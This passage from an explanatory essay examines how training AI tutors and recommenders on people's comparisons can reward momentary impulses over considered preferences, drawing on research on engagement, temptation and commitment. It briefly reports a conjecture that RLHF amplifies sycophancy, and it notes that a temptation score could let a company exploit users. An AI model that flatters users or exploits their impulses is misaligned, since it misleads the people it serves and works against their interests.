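In each formula, the first term covers the items she wanted and the second covers the ones she looked at because she couldn't stop. If the benefit would be negative, she foresees this and stays away. The table gives an example with v = 3, W = 1 and q = 0.5.

| Moreishness (p) | Items per session | Benefit to the user |
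|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |

A platform that chose p to maximise session length would stop at 0.8, where users get no benefit. If it went any further, they would suddenly quit. In this model, the platform may do this while sincerely wanting to help its users, because it takes long sessions as a sign that they are happy.

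Sometimes that assumption is right. Suppose the platform finds content that keeps the thoughtful self interested for longer, so that q rises to 0.75 while p stays at 0. Sessions now last 4 items and the benefit is 8. Sessions would also last 4 items if q stayed at 0.5 and p rose to two thirds, but the benefit would be only 2. The platform can't tell from session length which of these has happened, so Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using surveys as outside evidence. Surveys would play the same role as a measure of c in the tutor example.

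They also prove that maximising session length is nearly harmless if no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable. Many requests to an AI model, such as asking for the capital of Mongolia, may resemble this case, and immediate votes on the answers are good evidence of what people want. Immediate votes would be much less reliable for homework the night before a deadline. A developer who used only those votes would see the hint win 27% of the time and would train the tutor to give solutions.

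Kleinberg and colleagues treat the thoughtful self's preferences as the user's real ones, which assumes an answer to the dispute about which choice should count. Their model is also purely theoretical, so it doesn't measure how moreish any real product is.

A similar worry applies to flattery. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) conjectures, but doesn't test, that a reward model will favour agreement with the user more if the people who write the requests also judge the answers than if independent annotators do. That would make sense if agreement is pleasant immediately and correction is useful later.

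Relying only on comparisons made at a distance can cause the opposite error. In an earlier example, the solution gave the student 110 units of relief and the hint gave her 100 units of later benefit, but a well-rested annotator estimated the relief at only 60. If annotators make this mistake and otherwise judge like advance choosers, the hint leads by 0.5 × (100 − 60)/25 = 0.8 and wins 69% of their comparisons, although the solution is better for the student by 10 units. Hiring more annotators who make the same mistake would make the developer more confident in the wrong ranking.

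The student's own votes would show that something was wrong, since she would pick the hint only about 8% of the time. But the developer would have one set of comparisons that favours the hint and another that strongly favours the solution, and the developer would see the same pattern if the hint were better and the student were very present-biased. Advance comparisons reliably reveal the better answer only if the people making them know how much relief the student is giving up.

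## How can comparisons be collected so that the difference is kept?

A developer can label each comparison as a choice for later or a choice for now, and fit a separate score to each kind. When the two scores conflict, someone still has to decide how much weight each one gets. If the weights are wrong, the tutor will give solutions to students who would be better off with hints, or hints to students who need the solution. The weights make no difference if students stop using the tutor.

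### Recording when and for whom

The easiest change is to also ask, with every comparison, who will use the answer and when. A record for the calculus problem would include a label such as "my own homework, due tomorrow" or "someone else's homework, date unknown". With this label in its input, the reward model can score the same answer separately for each situation.

A developer needs few labelled comparisons to detect the gap if it is large. In the example from the previous section, the hint won 62% of advance comparisons and 27% of immediate ones. About 30 comparisons of each kind would give her an 80% chance of detecting that gap. She would need nearly 1,600 of each to have the same chance of detecting a gap between 55% and 50%.

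A paid annotator doesn't know when a stranger will use the answer, but the developer can supply a date. She could tell a random half of the annotators that the stranger's problem sheet is due tomorrow, and the rest that it is due next month. If the two groups choose differently, timing affects the choices even of people who have nothing to gain from the answer.

Even with labels, someone must decide what the tutor should do at eleven at night, when the label is "now" and the solution has the higher score. In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) argues that a single pooled score doesn't capture how urgency and stress affect what a person wants, and proposes systems that detect such circumstances and adapt to them. Adapting is clearly right for a nurse who needs a dosage quickly, but it could give the student the solution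 on the nights when she had planned to do without it.

### Asking the same student twice

To observe a reversal directly, the developer has to ask one student about the same two answers twice. She could take a problem from the November sheet, show it to the student in September with a hint and a solution, and ask which the student would want. In November, when the student is stuck on that problem, the tutor offers the same choice again.

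Once the student has read the full solution to compare it with the hint, the hint is no use to her, so in November the tutor would have to describe the two answers ("a pointer to the line where you went wrong" or "the complete working") instead of showing them. It should use the same descriptions in September. Some students should be asked only in November, because a first choice can influence the second. This seems to have happened with the Amsterdam employees who felt they ought to take the snack they had ordered.

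*Regulating the AI Tutor* (2026) describes a study with a similar structure. Before a maths session with an AI chatbot, 106 German ninth-graders saw a list of eight kinds of help, including hints without answers and final solutions, and chose the ones they hoped to get. The researchers stored the chats, so they could check whether students who planned to get hints went on to ask for solutions. But the students made these plans in the same lesson, just before the chat, so they were probably in much the same state of mind both times.

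Plans made further ahead may be a poor guide if students don't yet know what they want. *Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) asked 25 people to imagine buying a sweater with an AI agent's help. For each of ten features, people could state a preference or first ask for examples or an explanation. Everyone asked for help with at least one feature. They stated a preference in 85% of cases after seeing examples and 75% after an explanation. A student who has never had a guided hint may likewise not know whether she wants one, so the developer should let her try one before asking what she prefers. The study doesn't show whether the new preferences lasted, since any stated preference counted as a success.

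Students may also say what sounds respectable when surveyed. In *Help Me, But Don't Track Me* (2026), a survey of 330 students, only 3.0% wanted an AI tutor to give them the correct answer directly, and 54.9% wrote that it never should. Some of them might have answered differently with a problem sheet due the next morning.

### Two scores and a weight

With both kinds of comparison, the developer can fit an advance score and an immediate score, and combine them by a rule that anyone can inspect:

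Combined lead of the hint = w × advance lead + (1 − w) × immediate lead

Here w is the weight on the advance score, from 0 to 1. On an ordinary night in the tutor example, the hint leads by 0.5 on the advance score and trails by 1 on the on-the-spot score, so the tutor gives the hint if w is above two thirds. When the developer pooled the votes, a similar tipping point depended on how many votes of each kind she happened to collect, but now she has to choose the weight herself.

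In the earlier case of an exhausted student, the solution gives 110 units of relief, but people choosing in advance guess only 60. The hint leads by 0.8 in their choices, even though the solution is better by 10 units. When people choose on the spot, the hint trails by 2.4.

| Weight on the advance score | Ordinary night (hint better by 25) | Exhausted night (solution better by 10) |
|---|---|---|
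| 0 | Solution (too indulgent) | Solution |
| 0.5 | Solution (too indulgent) | Solution |
| 0.7 | Hint | Solution |
| 1 | Hint | Hint (too paternalistic) |

Any weight between about 0.67 and 0.75 gives the better answer on both nights, but only because of the particular numbers in this example. If people had guessed the relief at 30, no weight would work for both nights.

The meaning of the weight also depends on how carefully people choose. If the students answered the September question half-heartedly and the advance lead on the ordinary night shrank from 0.5 to 0.25, the tutor would need a w above 0.8 to give the hint. The developer could check for this by repeating some comparisons to see how often people contradict themselves within a session.

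Another way to get two scores is to use both choices and ratings. In *Recommendation and Temptation*, Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024) give every item a score for enrichment, its lasting value to the user, and another for temptation, its immediate appeal. They assume that both scores affect what people choose and how they rate it, but that enrichment has more weight in ratings. In their simulations, a typical user gives enrichment a weight of about 0.25 when choosing and 0.75 when rating.

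Suppose the hint scores 8 for enrichment and 2 for temptation, and the solution scores 4 and 8. The student chooses the solution, by 7 to 3.5, but afterwards rates the hint higher, by 6.5 to 5. A developer who knew the weights could calculate the original scores from these totals. In practice she has to estimate the weights too. The method also depends on the assumption about ratings, which may not hold if the student rates the solution straight after copying it out, because her rating may mostly reflect relief.

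A separate temptation score can also do harm, because it shows what a user finds hard to resist. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022) reports a simulation with 150 users in which one recommender was given only their preferences and another only their irrationalities. Both were equally good at getting users to watch the videos they recommended. This equality follows from a symmetry in the model, but the danger is still real, since a company that wanted to sell more subscriptions could set w to 0.

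### Who sets the weight?

Anwar and colleagues suggest letting users choose at the outset between the proposed recommender and one that maximises engagement. They don't regard their system as paternalistic, since it only serves one of a person's two selves, and they expect users to choose it every time because that same self makes the choice. But this is also a reason to distrust the result. If the company asked at eleven at night instead, the other self would choose, so the answer may depend on who sets the time.

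A teacher could set the weight instead. In *PIVOT* (2026), people who have taught maths to younger pupils use simple controls to change how an AI tutor responds, then compare it with a tutor that follows only written instructions. A teacher knows what will be in the exam and how much practice the class needs, but she doesn't know when one of her students has been up since five. A class-wide setting of "hints only" would therefore be too strict for some students on some nights.

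If the developer sets the weight, her own revenue may influence it. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (Benthall and Shekman, 2023) draws on the law on fiduciaries, such as trustees and doctors, who must act with loyalty and care towards the people who rely on them. In its procedure, the designer first settles the context in which the system will work and identifies those people. She then assesses their interests as part of the technical design, possibly using machine learning. When interests conflict, a fiduciary may weigh them unequally, but not for her own benefit. Under such a duty, a developer could lower w because students were exhausted, but not because solutions kept them subscribed. She would still have to decide whether she owed the duty to the student, the student's parents or the school that pays for the tutor. Benthall and Shekman take no position on which AI systems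 the law should treat this way.

### Binding the tutor, with a way out

A "hints only" setting, a study mode or a time limit isn't a commitment if the user can switch it off. Saig and Rosenfeld, in *Learning to Take a Break*, note that most platforms offer break reminders, but users have to set them up themselves. They propose learning a schedule of breaks for each user. This could help people who would never set a limit, but the platform would then decide when they have had enough.

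A setting that the student couldn't change would give her the wrong kind of help on the exhausted night. A better design might let her unlock the solution at any time but deliver it half an hour later. If half an hour is long enough to count as the future, her β of 0.5 halves the relief as well as the later benefit. On the ordinary night, the solution is then worth 37.5 to her and the hint 50, so she takes the hint. On the exhausted night, the relief counts as 55, so she asks for the solution and waits. The delay removes her present bias but still lets her act on what she knows about that evening.

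Her requests would also be useful data. If she asks for the solution and cancels during the wait, the request was probably a passing impulse. If she often waits the full half hour, her September plan may have been too strict.

Nobody knows whether half an hour is long enough. If the problem sheet is due at midnight, a half-hour wait starting at 11.40 has the same effect as a refusal. Many students might also never turn the setting on, just as about half the grocery customers never gave up the chance to make swaps.

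An exit can also be so easy that using it shows little about commitment. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) describes a seven-week randomised trial on the learning platform Eedi. Students who made a mistake got either a prewritten hint or a chat with a tutor, and they could cancel the chat at any time, even before the tutor's first message. Cancelling was an immediate choice against help, but it didn't break a plan, because the students hadn't asked for the tutoring in advance.

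### Will students simply leave?

The strongest objection to all these designs is that people will drop a system that serves their plans but ignores their wants. A student whose tutor makes her wait can open another chatbot and paste in the problem. *Recommendation and Temptation* gives a similar example from one author's DVD subscription. The first disc was *Lawrence of Arabia*, which the author returned unwatched after four months and finally saw on a 15-hour flight, with little else to do.

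Anwar and colleagues therefore judge a recommendation by what the user ends up doing:

Expected value = P × value of the item + (1 − P) × value of what she does instead

Here P is the chance that the student accepts the recommendation. Suppose the hint is 25 units better for her than the full solution, but half the time she leaves and gets the solution elsewhere. If the full solution counts as 0, offering the hint is worth 12.5 on average. A half-finished solution, with the last steps left for her, might be only 15 units better than the full one, but if she accepts it 90% of the time, offering it is worth 13.5. The tutor would then help her more by offering the half-finished solution, even though it demands less of her than the hint.

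Some evidence suggests that such a compromise is possible. *An exploratory behavioral and electroencephalographic study of artificial intelligence-assisted learning modes* (2026) compared high-school students using AI as a tutor, a collaborator or a solver. Students showed the most signs of actively processing the material in tutor mode and the fewest in solver mode. They also showed more signs of stress in tutor mode than in the other two, which didn't differ detectably. So collaborator mode got students to do more of the thinking than solver mode did, without a clear rise in stress. The study is exploratory, and signs of processing aren't the same as learning.

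Anwar and colleagues tested their rule in simulations with 1,000 users and 250 items. It gave users more enrichment than four alternatives, one of which was to recommend the most enriching items. It also did better in a test with real film ratings from the website MovieLens, but the researchers had to simulate which films people would have chosen. In both tests, the simulated users behaved as the model assumes, so the results can't show whether real users would stay.

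The best evidence from real people is an experiment with news articles. In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) had 898 people rate how much they actually wanted to read each article and how much they ideally would want to. The researchers used these ratings to train models that predicted both ratings from how likely a person was to read other articles now or save them for later.

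They then recruited 6,488 new participants, who rated 42 articles in this way and were each recommended one of ten other articles. The recommendation was either the article the models predicted they would actually want most, the one the models predicted they would ideally want most, or a random one. The main comparison covers the 2,504 people in the first two groups whose two predicted favorites were different articles.

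| Outcome | Actual preferences | Ideal preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the recommended article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it (out of 7) | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off after reading it (out of 7) | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt their time was well spent (out of 7) | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would pay per month | $1.84 | $2.19 |
| Likely to use the service again (out of 7) | 3.30 | 3.48 |

These results support half of the objection. People turned down the ideal recommendation more often and enjoyed it less. But contrary to the objection, they said they were slightly more likely to use the service again.

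The benefit also seems large enough to make up for the lost readers. Everyone had to read the recommended article whatever they chose, so the ratings include people who would normally have skipped it. Suppose that those who declined had instead read something they rated 1, the bottom of the scale for feeling better off. The average would then be 2.16 with ideal recommendations (0.40 × 3.91 + 0.60 × 1) and 2.14 with actual ones (0.52 × 3.20 + 0.48 × 1). If the alternative were any better, the ideal recommender's advantage would be larger. This assumes that people who choose an article would rate it about the same as those who don't.

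But the experiment was an easy test of whether people would stay. Anyone who declined the recommendation got a random article from the same ten, whereas a real user could switch to a different app. After reading one article, participants said whether they would come back, but nobody checked whether they did. A stated intention to return is an advance choice, so it may favour the worthier service for the same reason that people order fruit for next week. The ideal ratings aren't quite advance choices, because asking what people would "ideally" want encourages respectable answers without specifying a date.

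Serving only people's immediate wants can drive them away too. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, users stay away from a platform once they expect to waste too much time on it. Anwar and colleagues also cite a study of Twitter in which users were more satisfied with political tweets selected using their stated preferences than with those the engagement-based system recommended.

### Learning from who comes back

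If people return to what does them good, a developer could use their visits as evidence of lasting value without asking them anything. Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, develop this idea with a Hawkes process, a model in which each event temporarily makes further events more likely. After a visit, the extra rate of return at time t is:

A·a·e^(−at) + B·b·e^(−bt)

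A is the expected number of extra visits due to impulse, and B is the number due to lasting value. These effects fade at rates a and b respectively, and the model assumes that impulse fades faster. In most of the simulations, a is 4 and b is 1. If A and B are equal, impulse has four times as much influence as value immediately after a visit but only about a fifth as much one unit of time later, so late returns are mostly evidence of value.

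Agarwal and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the two effects can be separated with enough data. In simulations, recommendations based on estimated value gave users about as much benefit as the model allowed, while those based on engagement did much worse when impulse and value conflicted. The method cannot separate the two effects if they fade at the same rate. It also leaves out long-term addiction, and the researchers had not yet tested it on real users.

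The method needs a lot of data. Some of the simulations used about a million visits by a single user, whereas a student who opened her tutor every day for ten years would make 3,650 visits. The researchers suggest pooling people who behave alike, but then the developer has to identify who is alike before knowing what they value.

For a tutor, more return visits may even be a sign of worse teaching. A student who has understood integration may not need help again until the next topic, while one who copies out solutions will be back with every problem sheet.
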